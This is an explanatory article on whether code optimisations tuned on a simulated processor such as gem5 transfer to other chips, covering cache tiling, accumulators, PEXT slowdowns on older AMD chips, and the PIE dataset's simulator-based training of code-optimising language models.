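# Do code optimisations tuned on one simulated processor work on others?

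## What a simulated processor is, and how code can fit it too closely

Code optimisation means changing a program so that it produces the same output in less time. Programmers do some of this by hand, and compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions, do much more. Automated optimisers now go further by searching through large numbers of compiler settings, rewriting the source code with a language model, or using a coding agent that repeatedly edits and times the program. All of these methods need a score for each version they try, and the obvious score is the program's running time.

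Timings on real computers vary even when the code doesn't change. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, reran unchanged code on their training machines, and its rank against a fixed table of human solutions moved by 41.2 percentage points on average. They got steadier timings from a separate cluster that isolates each run. Another option is to time the code on a simulated processor, which is software that imitates a chip and returns the same figure every time. But a simulator imitates a particular chip, with fixed cache sizes and instruction timings. An optimiser scored on that simulator may produce code that suits the imitated chip but brings smaller gains on others, or even runs slower there than the original code.

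### What differs from chip to chip

An instruction set is the list of instructions a program may use, such as x86 on Intel and AMD processors or Arm on most phones. The microarchitecture is how a particular chip carries out those instructions. Many microarchitectures can share one instruction set, so the same compiled program can run on laptops built ten years apart. *uops.info* (2018) measured instruction performance across the generations of Intel's Core processors. It reports that their broad structure is stable over time, while the lower-level details may differ considerably.

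Patterson's guide *Modern Microprocessors* (2001, with updates up to 2026) describes the stages in which a processor handles an instruction: fetching it, decoding it, executing it and storing the result. A *pipeline* overlaps these stages, so that one instruction is decoding while the one before it executes. *Pipeline width* is the number of instructions the chip can handle side by side in one clock cycle. Patterson puts it at 2 for Arm's Cortex-A73, 8 for Intel's Skylake and 12 for Intel's later Golden Cove.

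*Latency* is the number of cycles between an instruction starting to execute and its result being ready. It is one cycle for an integer addition and over a dozen for an integer division. *Throughput*, as Agner Fog's *Instruction tables* define it, is the largest number of instructions of one kind that a chip can execute per cycle when none of them depends on another's result. A multiplier with a latency of four cycles may still accept a new multiplication every cycle, so a long chain in which each multiplication depends on the previous result takes about four times as long as the same number of independent multiplications.

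With *out-of-order execution*, the chip runs later instructions whose inputs are ready while an earlier one waits. The *branch predictor* guesses which path the program will take at a fork, such as an if-statement, so that the pipeline can keep going. Forks come up about every six instructions, and a wrong guess made the Pentium Pro discard 10 to 15 cycles of work.

A *cache* is a small, fast memory on the chip that keeps copies of recently used data. On AMD's Zen 4, the nearest cache holds 32 KB and responds in 4 cycles, the next holds 1 MB and takes 14, and main memory takes 140 or more. The nearest data cache was 16 KB on a late Pentium 4 and is 128 KB on Apple's M-series chips, so a block of data that fits in one chip's nearest cache can be several times larger than another's.

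### What gem5 does with a program

gem5 is an open-source simulator that computer architects use to try out designs in software. It is a *cycle-level* simulator, meaning that it models what the parts of the imagined chip are doing from one clock cycle to the next. Lowe-Power, Ahmad and colleagues (2020), in *The gem5 Simulator*, describe how people use it. The user supplies a compiled program and a script, in the Python language, that describes a machine: the type of processor core, its width, the size and speed of each cache, the kind of main memory. One complete setting of these parameters is a *configuration*, and it stands for one processor. gem5 then runs the program on that machine and returns the program's ordinary output together with a set of statistics, the simulated runtime among them.

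gem5 advances simulated time from one event to the next, and *Anatomy of the gem5 Simulator* (Söderström and Yao, 2025) traces the steps. When a program reads a number from memory, for example, the model of an out-of-order core fetches and decodes the instruction, assigns it a register and issues it. The read request then goes to the model of the nearest cache. If the data is there, that model schedules a reply for a later cycle. If not, it passes the request to the next cache level or to the memory controller, and the reply arrives later still. Each step is an event in a queue. gem5 takes the next event, works out its effects and adds any new events that follow from it. When the program ends, the simulated clock shows its runtime.

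gem5 offers several models of the core, and they differ a lot in detail. The simplest executes each instruction without any delay and makes no attempt at accurate cycle counts, while the out-of-order model follows every stage of the pipeline. A runtime "from gem5" therefore means little until one knows which core model and which configuration produced it.

The simulated count does not depend on how busy the host computer is, because every delay in the count comes from the configuration or from the state of the simulated parts. A heavy load only makes the simulation take longer to finish. Identical inputs therefore give identical counts. Andreas Hansson (2014) made this point in a mailing-list thread, *non-determinism in GEM5 stats*, to a user who had seen a cache miss rate of 17% in one run and 5% in another. The user had typed the launch command by hand into the simulated Linux machine,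 so the runs had different inputs, each beginning at a different moment and from a slightly different state.

A simulator can give the same count on every run, yet a small change in its configuration can shift that count noticeably. *Variability in Architectural Simulations of Multi-threaded Workloads*, by Alameldeen and Wood, describes simulations of a database on a 16-processor machine in which only the delay of main memory changed, in steps from 80 to 90 nanoseconds. The machine with 84-nanosecond memory ran 7% faster than the one with 81-nanosecond memory, even though its memory was slower, because the change in delay had led the operating system to schedule its threads in a different order. This simulator was also deterministic, so it would reproduce the 7% difference on every rerun. Single-threaded programs are much less prone to this effect, but the finding still matters for training.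 Random noise differs from run to run and tends to average out, whereas a quirk of a fixed configuration gives the same reward every time, so an optimiser that finds one is rewarded each time for exploiting it.

### Measuring what carries over

Write T(p, c) for the runtime of program p on configuration c. The speedup of p on c is then

T(original, c) / T(p, c)

so that a speedup of 2 means half the original time. Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*, use the same ratio for PIE, a dataset of program pairs with timings from one simulated Intel Skylake.

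Now take two processors, A and B. Let p_A be the fastest version an optimiser finds when it runs its search on A, and p_B the fastest it finds on B. The version p_B is the *native optimum* for B. The *transfer loss* from A to B compares the two on B:

T(p_A, B) / T(p_B, B)

A value of 1 means that code tuned for A runs as fast on B as code tuned for B, and 1.25 means that it takes 25% longer. Measuring this requires a *crossover test*, which involves optimising the code separately for each processor and then timing both versions on both processors. The runtimes below are invented and given in milliseconds.

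| Invented example 1 | Timed on A | Timed on B |
|---|---|---|
| Original program | 100 | 120 |
| p_A (tuned on A) | 40 | 60 |
| p_B (tuned on B) | 44 | 48 |

The version p_A has a speedup of 100/40 = 2.5 on A and 120/60 = 2.0 on B. Code tuned for B (bottom row) reaches 120/48 = 2.5 on B, so the transfer loss of p_A there is 60/48 = 1.25. Someone who timed only p_A would miss this loss and would probably report that the optimisation carries over. The transfer loss of p_B on A is only 44/40 = 1.10, so p_B is the better choice for someone who has to ship a single program for both chips, although timings on A alone would favour p_A.

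In a *reversal*, a change that speeds up code on one processor makes it slower than the original on another. As a hypothetical example, replacing a calculation with a large table of precomputed answers could cause a reversal if the table fits in the first processor's cache but not the second's.

| Invented example 2 | Timed on A | Timed on B |
|---|---|---|
| Original program | 100 | 120 |
| p_A (tuned on A) | 40 | 150 |
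| p_B (tuned on B) | 70 | 80 |

The speedup of p_A on A is still 2.5, but on B it is 120/150 = 0.8, so the user would have been better off leaving the program unchanged. The transfer loss is 150/80, or about 1.9.

The speedup of p_A on B equals the speedup of p_B on B divided by the transfer loss. In the second example, 1.5 divided by 1.875 gives 0.8. A reversal therefore happens exactly when the transfer loss is larger than the speedup available on B. If a better algorithm makes a program 50 times faster on every chip, a transfer loss of 2 still leaves a speedup of 25, but a loss of only 1.1 cancels a 10% gain from tuning.

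In every crossover test, the native optimum is only the best version that one search found, and a second search on the same processor may find a different one. If the results of two searches on B differ by 5%, a transfer loss of 1.05 is not evidence of a real loss. A search on B that finds a poor version can even push the figure below 1.

### Three ways for tuned code to fail

Code that shines in the simulator can disappoint elsewhere for three separate reasons, which call for different remedies.

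The target may be a different processor from the one simulated. Even if the simulator reproduces chip A perfectly, code tuned on it can run slower on chip B because B has a smaller cache or a narrower pipeline. Tuning on B would address this, but simulating A more accurately would not. Domain randomisation, which means training in a simulator that draws its parameters afresh from a range, might also help.

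The simulator may also misrepresent the processor it is meant to model. Lowe-Power and colleagues acknowledge that some gem5 models can be imprecise, and note that most real systems are proprietary and complex. Whoever writes a configuration has to fill gaps because, according to *uops.info*, Intel's manuals give latency and throughput only for commonly used instructions. In *Are Cycle Accurate Simulations a Waste of Time?*, Weaver and McKee tested an older, different simulator. They matched it as closely as they could to a real machine and found its cycles per instruction off by 22.6% on integer programs and 46.4% on floating-point ones. Such errors do not always mislead an optimiser. If the simulator overstates the runtime of every version of the code by 30%, the error cancels out of the speedup and the ranking of versions stays the same. But if the error is larger for one version than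 for another, the optimiser may choose the wrong one.

The target processor may also have a different instruction set. *KernelShift* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, describes hardware as a pair, h = (I, m), where I is the instruction set and m the microarchitecture. If only m changes, a program still runs, but at a different speed. A change in I can stop the program from running, or let it run correctly without using the new chip's best instructions. For instance, Arm's recent matrix extension adds instructions that work on two-dimensional tiles of numbers, but a matrix multiplication built on the older vector instructions gives the right answer without using the new ones. Varying cache sizes and pipeline widths in a simulator does not prepare code for a different instruction set.

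Timing p_A on a real chip A helps to separate these cases. If p_A already performs worse than expected there, the problem is the simulator. If it performs well on the real A but badly on a B with the same instruction set, the problem is the difference between the processors.

### Moving the code or moving the optimiser

So far the question has been whether a finished program tuned on A runs well on B. A second question is whether the optimiser can produce good code for B when B is its new target. The answers can differ, because code that a compiler search tuned on A may run poorly on B, while the same search, run again on B, finds p_B by definition. The method therefore transfers completely even when the code it produced for A does not, but it needs a new round of timings on B.

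A trained language model is a harder case, because its weights retain whatever it learned on A. Whether it can adapt its code to B depends largely on its input. In Huang and colleagues' formulation, an optimiser takes in the program, some context such as data types, and the target hardware, so its output can change with the target. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a prompt that contains a slow C++ program and a request to make it faster, but doesn't mention a processor. Such a model has no basis for writing different code for A and B, so asking whether the optimiser works on B amounts to asking whether its code does.

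Ramasubramanian and colleagues also used simulated timing as the training reward, with a correct rewrite scored by its speedup in gem5 and an incorrect one scored zero. This kind of training builds preferences that speed up code only on the simulated chip into the model's weights, where they can affect every program it writes afterwards. A one-off search that fitted the simulator too closely would affect only one program. Testing on the same configuration cannot reveal the problem, because the same preferences also speed up code in the test.

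## Three code changes whose benefit depends on the processor

Chips differ in cache size, pipeline width and the speed of individual instructions, and each difference can determine whether a well-known code change helps. Cache size matters when multiplying matrices in tiles, and pipeline width matters when splitting a sum over several running totals. Instruction speed matters when using a pair of bit-handling instructions that some AMD chips execute very slowly.

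### Matrix multiplication and cache size

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications, each followed by an addition. The textbook program does them in three nested loops. In one common ordering, it multiplies a number from the first matrix by a whole row of the second and adds the products to a row of the result. Finishing that row requires reading the entire second matrix. If that matrix is larger than the cache, its first rows have left the cache by the time the program needs them again, so the program fetches the whole matrix n times, or n³ numbers in all. This can slow the program severely. Pingali, in *Cache Models and Program Transformations*, gives a speed of 6 million operations per second for three plain loops on an UltraSPARC III chip with a peak of 2 billion.

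*Cache blocking*, or tiling, cuts each matrix into square tiles of b by b numbers. The program multiplies tile by tile and does all the work on a pair of tiles while both are in the cache. It needs room for three tiles at once, one from each input matrix and one from the result. A double, the usual format for such numbers, takes 8 bytes, so the condition for a good fit is

3 × 8 × b² ≤ cache size in bytes

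Each matrix has n/b tiles along a side, which makes (n/b)³ tile multiplications. Each of these fetches two input tiles of b² words, so the total traffic into the cache is

(n/b)³ × 2b² = 2n³/b words

The result tile stays in the cache until it is complete, so it adds little memory traffic. Doubling the tile width b therefore halves the traffic, as long as the tiles still fit in the cache.

In this example, one chip has a 1 MiB cache (1,048,576 bytes) and the other has a 256 KiB cache (262,144 bytes). The larger size is realistic, since AMD's *Next Generation “Zen 5” Core* (2024) lists a second-level cache of 1 MB. Tiles of 200 need 960,000 bytes and fit only in the larger cache, while tiles of 100 need 240,000 bytes and fit in both. The calculated traffic for matrices with 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns is as follows.

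| Input words fetched, in millions | 1 MiB cache | 256 KiB cache |
|---|---|---|
| No tiles | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Tiles of 100 | 160 | 160 |
| Tiles of 200 | 80 | about 8,000 |

The last figure is so high because a single tile of size 200 takes 320,000 bytes, more than the whole smaller cache. The program sweeps through this tile once for every row of the other input tile. If the cache discards the data unused for longest, each part of the tile is discarded shortly before the next sweep reaches it, and every read goes to slower memory. Tiling then saves nothing, and its extra loops would probably make the program slightly slower than the original, which would be a reversal.

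Some real caches use a different rule for discarding data and would keep part of the tile between sweeps. But even the best possible rule could keep only 82% of it. Fetching the other 18% on each sweep would move about 1,450 million words in total, nine times the traffic with tiles of 100.

Here, a tile that is too small for the chip doubles the traffic, while one that is too large multiplies it by 9 to 50. The gap in runtime may be even wider. With tiles that fit, the chip does b/2 multiplications for every word it fetches, or 50 for the smaller tile and 100 for the larger. If it can fetch a word in the time that 50 multiplications take, the doubled traffic adds almost no runtime, because fetching and arithmetic overlap. With the oversized tile, the chip does only about one multiplication per fetched word, so the arithmetic has to wait for data. Someone who ships one program for both chips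 should choose a tile size of 100, although someone who timed it only on the 1 MiB chip would choose 200.

Measurements from real machines support the general picture but suggest that the formula is too simple. *The Cache Performance and Optimization of Blocked Algorithms* (Lam, Rothberg and Wolf, 1991) reports that blocking for both the registers and the cache made matrix multiplication 4.3 times faster on a DECstation 3100 and 3.0 times faster on an IBM RS/6000, which already had faster memory.

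They also found that the best tile is often much smaller than the cache. The DECstation's cache could hold an 88 by 88 tile, but even with 56 by 56 tiles, the code ran at twice the rate on a 300 by 300 matrix as on a 293 by 293 one. This happened because the cache was *direct-mapped*, meaning that each memory address can go in only one place. In an n by n matrix, the rows of a tile lie n words apart in memory, and for some values of n several rows map to the same places and displace one another, even though the rest of the cache has room. Averaged over many matrix sizes, a tile that filled a 1,024-word cache caused more than ten times as many misses as the best tile, which was 12 by 12 and took up 14% of the cache. For a cache 16 times larger, the best tile took up only 3%.

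The condition on b is therefore an upper limit, and the best value below it depends on the matrix as well as the chip. Lam and colleagues found that in caches with four possible places for each address, the average number of misses stayed nearly flat as tiles grew, but some matrix sizes still had many misses.

Their preferred remedy was to copy each tile into one continuous stretch of memory before using it, so that its rows no longer evict one another from the cache. In their model of a direct-mapped cache, a copied tile that filled between a quarter of the cache and all of it caused at most 6% more misses than the minimum. By that estimate, one tile size would be nearly ideal for two caches that differ fourfold in size, like those in the table. Copying can therefore make a tile size much more portable, though a tile larger than the cache is still a bad choice.

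### Avoiding a fixed tile size

Some numerical libraries search for the fastest code on each machine. When a user installs ATLAS, a linear algebra library from the late 1990s, it generates many versions of its matrix multiplication, times them on that computer and keeps the fastest. FFTW, a Fourier transform library, can search while the program is running. It times several ways of breaking up a transform of the requested size and returns a plan that the program can reuse for later transforms of that size.

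This approach moves the optimiser, rather than the finished code, to the new chip, so the search must be repeated there. Installing ATLAS can take hours. FFTW's more thorough planning can take far longer than one transform, so it saves time only in a program that performs many. Both must also handle noisy timings on the target machine.

*Cache-Oblivious Algorithms*, a master's thesis by Prokop (1999), describes algorithms that need no search because they have no tile size to set. For matrix multiplication, the program cuts each matrix into quarters, which turns one large multiplication into eight half-sized ones, and then does the same to each of those. Eventually the pieces fit into the cache, whatever its size. Smaller pieces fit into the smaller levels of cache, so the same program adapts to every level in the chip.

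In the example with 2,000 rows, the pieces measure 1,000, then 500, 250, 125 and about 62. Pieces of 125 are the first to fit the 1 MiB cache, and pieces of 62 are the first to fit the 256 KiB one. The traffic formula gives roughly 130 million words for the larger cache and 260 million for the smaller, about 1.6 times the best figure in each column of the table. Halving never makes the pieces smaller than half the ideal size, so the traffic can at most about double. That increase is small compared with the 50-fold penalty for a tile that doesn't fit.

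The guarantee relies on a simplified cache, the *ideal-cache model*, which Leiserson (2010) defines in *Cache-Efficient Algorithms*. The model lets data go anywhere in the cache and assumes perfect foresight about what to discard. The foresight matters little, because a cache twice the size that discards the least recently used data has at most twice as many misses as the ideal one. Free placement is a stronger assumption, because real caches restrict where data can go, so the collisions that Lam and colleagues measured can still occur.

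The repeated splitting also takes time, because each split is a function call. For very small pieces, the calls would take longer than the arithmetic, so practical versions stop splitting at some small size and switch to an ordinary loop. Programmers usually tune this loop to a chip's registers and pipeline, which makes part of the code chip-specific again.

### Running totals and pipeline width

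A loop that adds up a list of numbers normally keeps one running total. Each addition depends on the result of the one before, so even a chip with two adders can only do them one at a time. The usual remedy is to keep several totals, known as *accumulators*. With two, one sums the numbers in even positions and the other sums those in odd positions, and the program adds the two totals at the end.

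Algorithmica's *Throughput Computing* gives a rule for how many accumulators keep the adders fully busy:

accumulators = latency × additions per cycle

If an addition takes four cycles and the chip can start two every cycle, eight additions can be in progress at once, and each needs a separate running total. The latencies and rates in the next table come from uops.info's *VADDPD (YMM, YMM, YMM)*, which covers an instruction that adds four pairs of doubles at once. The last column multiplies latency by rate to give the number of running totals needed.

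| Core | Latency in cycles | Additions per cycle | Accumulators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Haswell | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Intel Skylake | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Intel Alder Lake, performance core | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Intel Alder Lake, efficiency core | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| AMD Zen 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| AMD Zen 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Intel's Tremont, a small low-power core, has no such four-number instruction. It can start one addition of two doubles per cycle, each with a latency of three cycles, according to uops.info's *ADDSD (XMM, M64)*, so it needs three accumulators. The older Bonnell core needs five because its additions have a latency of five cycles.

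The best number rose from three on Haswell to eight on Skylake, then fell to four on Alder Lake's performance cores, so it does not rise steadily with newer designs. Alder Lake chips can also contain efficiency cores, so the best number may change when the operating system moves a running program from one kind of core to the other.

With k accumulators, the average time per addition is either the latency divided by k or the time the adders need, whichever is longer. Suppose the loop is tuned on Haswell, which leads to three accumulators. On Skylake this code takes 4/3 = 1.33 cycles per addition, while eight accumulators would take 0.5, so the transfer loss is about 2.7. Code tuned on Skylake, with eight accumulators, takes one cycle per addition on Haswell, the same as code with three, so the transfer loss is 1. It is therefore safer to choose somewhat too many accumulators than too few,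 whereas with tiles it was safer to choose a value that is too small. These figures assume that the numbers being added are already in the nearest cache. If they have to come from main memory, the chip spends most of its time waiting for data and the number of accumulators matters much less.

A program can also have too many accumulators. Each needs a *register*, one of the few storage slots inside the core that instructions can refer to directly. When the registers run out, the compiler *spills* some totals, meaning it keeps them in memory. Every addition to a spilled total must then read it from the cache and write it back.

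Lecture slides from the University of Virginia (2023) give timings for 992 whole numbers, all held in the nearest cache, on the lecturer's laptop. The speedups in the last column follow from those timings.

| Accumulators | Cycles per number | Speedup over one accumulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 1.77 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 1.71 |
| 16 | 0.76 | 1.33 |

A second accumulator nearly doubled the loop's speed, and adding more gave no further gain. With 16, the compiler ran out of registers and spilled some values to memory, which raised the number of instructions by about a quarter compared with eight accumulators. The loop then took a third longer than with two accumulators, though it was still faster than with one. The number of accumulators at which spilling begins depends mainly on the instruction set, which fixes how many registers a program can name. That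 number is therefore about the same on Skylake and Zen 5, even though the best number of accumulators differs between them.

According to the slides, the time stopped falling at 0.57 cycles because it had reached the limit set by the pipeline width, which more accumulators cannot change. Each number requires about 2.25 operations, including the address calculation and the loop's bookkeeping, and the laptop can handle roughly four operations per cycle, so each number takes at least about 0.56 cycles. The lecturer marks the four as uncertain because Intel does not publish exact figures.

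By the same arithmetic, a chip that handles only two operations per cycle would need at least 1.13 cycles per number. That is more than the one-cycle minimum with a single accumulator, so the second accumulator, which nearly doubled the speed on the laptop, would not help on this chip.

Compilers often leave this change to the programmer or an automated optimiser. Splitting a sum changes the order of the additions, which can alter the last digits of a floating-point result, so compilers normally don't split floating-point sums unless the user permits it. According to the slides, a compiler also probably can't determine how often a loop will run. If the list is short, setting up and combining the extra totals may take more time than the split saves.

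### Two instructions that are fast on one vendor's chips

PEXT and PDEP are x86 instructions that rearrange the bits of a number. PEXT takes a number and a mask, picks out the number's bits wherever the mask has a 1, and packs them together. For example, the number 10110110 with the mask 10101010 gives 1101. PDEP does the reverse, spreading packed bits out to the positions marked by the mask. Both are useful in chess programs, data compression and other programs that store several small values inside one number. Without them, the same job takes a series of ordinary shifts and comparisons.

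Intel chips have had the PEXT and PDEP instructions since Haswell in 2013, and AMD chips since Excavator in 2015. But AMD chips before Zen 3 run them in *microcode*, a stored routine that replaces one instruction with many internal steps. *PEXT (R32, R32, M32)* and *PDEP (R64, R64, M64)*, both from uops.info, show how large the difference is.

| Core | Cycles per PEXT | Cycles per PDEP |
|---|---|---|
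| Intel Skylake | 1 | 1 |
| AMD Zen+ | 40 | 44 |
| AMD Zen 2 | 41 | 44 |
| AMD Zen 3 | 1 | 1 |
| AMD Zen 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

These figures are for long runs of independent instructions. Zen 2 needs 70 internal steps for the PEXT in the table and 119 for the PDEP. The processors differ less in latency, but the gap is still clear. Once the mask's memory address is available, a PEXT result takes 8 cycles on Skylake, 7 on Zen 3 and 22 on Zen 2, including the time to load the mask.

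The penalty may be even larger for some inputs. In *Zen3 supports fast PEXT aka BMI2*, a thread on a chess programming forum, a reply to Zhukov quotes the technology site AnandTech as finding that Zen 3 raised throughput by a factor of 250. The old routine probably takes longer when the mask selects more bits, which would explain why two sets of measurements disagree so much. If so, a simulator that assigns the instruction one fixed execution time would be wrong for many inputs.

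A reversal of this kind affected Java users. Since version 19, Java's standard library has had a method called compress that does what PEXT does, and the Java compiler replaces calls to the method with PEXT on any chip that supports the instruction. A developer reported to OpenJDK, the project that maintains Java's main open-source implementation, that this replacement had made a decoder slower than a simple loop. The report includes timings of the 64-bit method with and without the instruction.

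| Nanoseconds per call | Intel i7-9700K | AMD Ryzen 7 2700 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 16.2 | 28.6 |
| PEXT | 0.55 | 49.0 |

PEXT is 29 times faster than the ordinary code on the Intel chip but 1.7 times slower on the AMD chip. The AMD timings are noisy, with error margins of 5.3 and 8.5 nanoseconds, but their ranges do not overlap. The ranges for the 32-bit method do overlap, so the evidence of a slowdown is weaker for that method.

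In *RFR*, a review thread for the proposed fix, Karthikeyan (2026) later reported a much larger penalty. In a loop over 500 numbers on a Zen 2 machine, the 64-bit method took 9.0 microseconds with PEXT and 0.85 with ordinary instructions, a factor of more than ten. One plausible reason is that the chip can work on several numbers in the loop at once when it uses ordinary instructions, which a test of single calls doesn't capture. PEXT was slower in both tests, but how much slower depends heavily on the surrounding code.

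Timings from Intel chips alone would favour using PEXT wherever possible, and they would not show that this is a poor choice on Zen 2. PEXT is the right choice again on Zen 3 and later, so the difference is not simply between Intel and AMD.

### Picking a version on the user's machine

Developers usually handle such differences with *run-time dispatch*. They ship several versions of a function in one program, which identifies the processor at startup and selects a version. For example, the program could use PEXT on Skylake and Zen 3, and ordinary instructions on Zen 2.

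The check must establish that PEXT and PDEP are fast, not just that the chip supports them. A reader of Lemire (2018), *How fast can you bit-interleave 32-bit integers?*, pointed out that both instructions belong to an optional extension called BMI2, and that the GCC compiler offers a run-time test for it. This test prevents a crash on chips without the instructions, but Zen 2 passes it even though it runs them slowly. Java's compiler made this mistake by treating the instructions as fast on any chip that had BMI2.

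The proposed fix for Java adds a separate flag for chips on which these instructions are fast. The original report had suggested excluding AMD chips older than Zen 3, but the fix also excludes chips from Zhaoxin, another x86 manufacturer, because the instructions are slow on them for the same reason. With dispatch, someone therefore has to find out which chips belong on which list and update the lists as new chips appear. Dispatch also makes programs larger, and developers have to test every version, including those for chips they may not own. It can only handle differences that somebody already knows about.

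Compiler flags work differently because they take effect before the program reaches the user. GCC's -march=skylake flag lets the compiler use every instruction that Skylake supports, so the program may crash on a chip that lacks one of them. With -mtune=skylake, the compiler chooses and orders instructions to run fast on Skylake, but uses only those that the program's other settings allow. The program still runs on the same chips as before, though perhaps not as fast as it could on some of them. Setting -march to a chip also tunes for that chip unless the user sets -mtune separately.

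The Virginia slides show what -march can do for a loop that sums 64-bit integers. GCC normally produced an instruction that adds two pairs of numbers at a time, but with -march=skylake it used a wider one that adds four. Neither flag makes the program choose between versions at run time. To use the wider instruction on new chips and still support old ones, a developer needs dispatch or has to ship separate programs.

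### Changes that help on every chip

A better algorithm reduces the amount of work, so its benefit depends much less on the processor. For example, a loop that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n can be replaced by the formula n(n + 1)/2, which takes one addition, one multiplication and one halving. For n equal to a billion, the loop needs about a billion cycles if each addition takes one, while the formula needs perhaps ten. On a chip with a very slow multiplier, the formula might need 50 cycles, and the speedup would fall from 100 million to 20 million. No realistic difference in caches or pipelines could make the formula slower than the loop for an n this large.

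The Virginia slides include a more typical case, a function that counts how often the letter "a" appears in a text. Before looking at each character, its loop calls strlen, which measures the text's length by reading it from start to end. A text of 10,000 characters therefore takes about 100 million character reads. Calling strlen once before the loop cuts this to about 20,000 on any processor.

The processor can still matter for small inputs. When n is 3, the loop may be as fast as the formula, and the input size at which a better algorithm becomes faster than a simpler one can vary between processors.

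When an optimiser is judged by its average speedup, large gains from better algorithms can hide the loss of smaller gains. Suppose one program in ten becomes 50 times faster through a better algorithm, and the other nine become 10% faster through tuning to chip A. The average speedup on A is 5.99. If all nine tuning gains disappear on chip B but the algorithmic gain remains, the average falls only to 5.9.

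## Language models trained on timings from one simulated Intel Skylake

The PIE dataset established the practice of training language models to optimise code using simulated timings. Shypula and colleagues collected pairs of C++ programs that solve the same problem at different speeds, timed them all on one simulated Intel Skylake, and trained models to turn the slower program into the faster one. Because they used only one chip, it matters how much of the average speedup comes from better algorithms and how much from tuning to that chip. Several later projects reuse both the pairs and the simulator.

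### Why PIE uses a simulator

The programs come from CodeNet, IBM's collection of solutions to programming contest problems. Contestants often submit several solutions to one problem, and a slow attempt followed by a faster one shows how a person improved the program. CodeNet records a running time for each submission, but these times are unreliable. Shypula and colleagues found two submissions with identical code whose recorded times differed by a factor of 2.44.

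Timing the programs again on real hardware did not solve the problem. When the researchers timed pairs of identical programs, whose speedup should be 1, the mean speedup was 1.12 overall and 1.91 in the top 5% of pairs. The mean is above 1 partly because speedup is a ratio. If noise doubles the time of the first program in one pair and of the second program in another, the two speedups are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25.

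Noise on this scale is especially harmful when a method keeps only the fastest of several programs. If a model writes eight versions of a program, noise will often decide which one has the best time. gem5 removes this noise, with one exception that Shypula and colleagues mention in the instructions for their released code. The evaluation stops programs that take too long to simulate, and simulation takes longer on a slower host computer, so a program near the time limit can pass on one host and fail on another.

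The researchers compiled every program with GCC 9.3 at -O3, a high optimisation setting, so the speedups are in addition to the compiler's own optimisations. Labelling the dataset took 42.8 million gem5 runs, all on the same Skylake configuration. The training set has 77,967 pairs from 1,474 contest problems, and the test set has 978 pairs from 41 other problems.

### How the timings enter training

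A pair enters the dataset only if the later program is at least 10% faster in gem5. The dataset would therefore include an edit that gains 12% on the simulated Skylake and 3% on other chips, but exclude one that gains 6% on the simulated Skylake and 20% elsewhere. The researchers also made a smaller, high-quality set of 4,085 pairs from those with the largest speedups, taking up to four per problem.

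The timings also determine *performance tags*. During training, each faster program is labelled from 1 to 10 according to how close it is to the best time for that problem in the dataset. At test time, the model is prompted for a program tagged 10/10. The model therefore learns which features of code go with high tags on the simulated chip. If two solutions use the same algorithm but one has a detail that suits Skylake, they can receive different tags, and the model may learn to prefer that detail.

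Finally, in the main results, the model writes eight versions of each program, and only the correct version that runs fastest in gem5 counts. This selection does not change the model's weights, but it favours versions that suit the simulated chip. One of the other seven might be the fastest on the user's own processor.

PIE's training data is also limited in how closely it can fit the simulator. Contestants wrote most of the code to satisfy a contest's judging system, not a simulated Skylake, and the filter and tags can only select from what they wrote. Reinforcement learning with a gem5 reward, which Ramasubramanian and colleagues used, doesn't have this limit because the model can try code of its own.

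For PIE's synthetic examples, an off-the-shelf model wrote 3,314 new programs, a model already trained on PIE optimised them, and the researchers added 1,485 of the resulting pairs to the training data. If the second model had learned to favour optimisations that suit Skylake, these pairs could contain the same bias.

### The reported speedups

This study's 2023 models are long outdated, but the results show how much each use of the timings contributed.

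| Model and method | Speedup, one attempt | Speedup, fastest of eight |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked to reason step by step | 1.32 | 1.58 |
| GPT-4, shown similar pairs from PIE | 2.53 | 3.93 |
| CodeLlama 13B, trained on all pairs | 1.52 | 2.71 |
| CodeLlama 13B, trained on all pairs with tags | 2.95 | 5.65 |
| GPT-3.5, trained on high-quality and synthetic pairs | 3.02 | 6.86 |

The tags roughly doubled CodeLlama's speedup, though the share of programs that were correct on the first attempt fell from 55% to 39%. Individual programmers achieved an average speedup of 3.66. The fastest programs from the researchers' model reached 9.64, compared with 9.56 for the fastest human submissions to each problem.

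These averages count any incorrect or slower program as a speedup of 1, because the user can keep the original. That is fair on the simulated Skylake, where timings exist for both versions. On a second processor, the same rule would hide every case where a change that helped on Skylake slowed the program down. A program that ran at half its original speed would count the same as one that had not changed.

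The averages also depend heavily on a few problems. *ECO* (Kim, Hahn and colleagues, 2025), a later study that builds on PIE, found that three problems supply over 600 of the 978 test pairs, and one of them supplies 481. Large algorithmic gains on those three could therefore hide losses on the rest.

### Which of the learned edits depend on the chip

To see what their best model had learned, Shypula and colleagues examined 120 randomly chosen pairs of original and optimised programs by hand and sorted the changes into four classes. The percentages fit a total of 123 changes, so a few programs probably contained more than one. The last column of the table is inferred from how processors work, since nobody has measured it.

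| Class of change | Share | Typical edit | Would the gain carry over to another chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 34% | Replace a search with a formula | Nearly always |
| Input and output | 26% | Replace C++ input and output functions with C ones | Usually, but the size depends on the library and operating system |
| Data structure | 21% | Replace a growable list with a fixed array | Usually, but the size depends on the memory system |
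| Miscellaneous | 19% | Remove an unnecessary initialisation | Mostly, though some gains are small |

In one algorithmic example, the original program steps through about two million whole numbers to find the one the user typed, then prints its neighbours. The optimised version works out the range directly. In another, the original tests a million combinations of two numbers, and the optimised version uses a remainder calculation to avoid the inner loop. As with the formula for summing whole numbers, these gains would vary in size from chip to chip but would not disappear.

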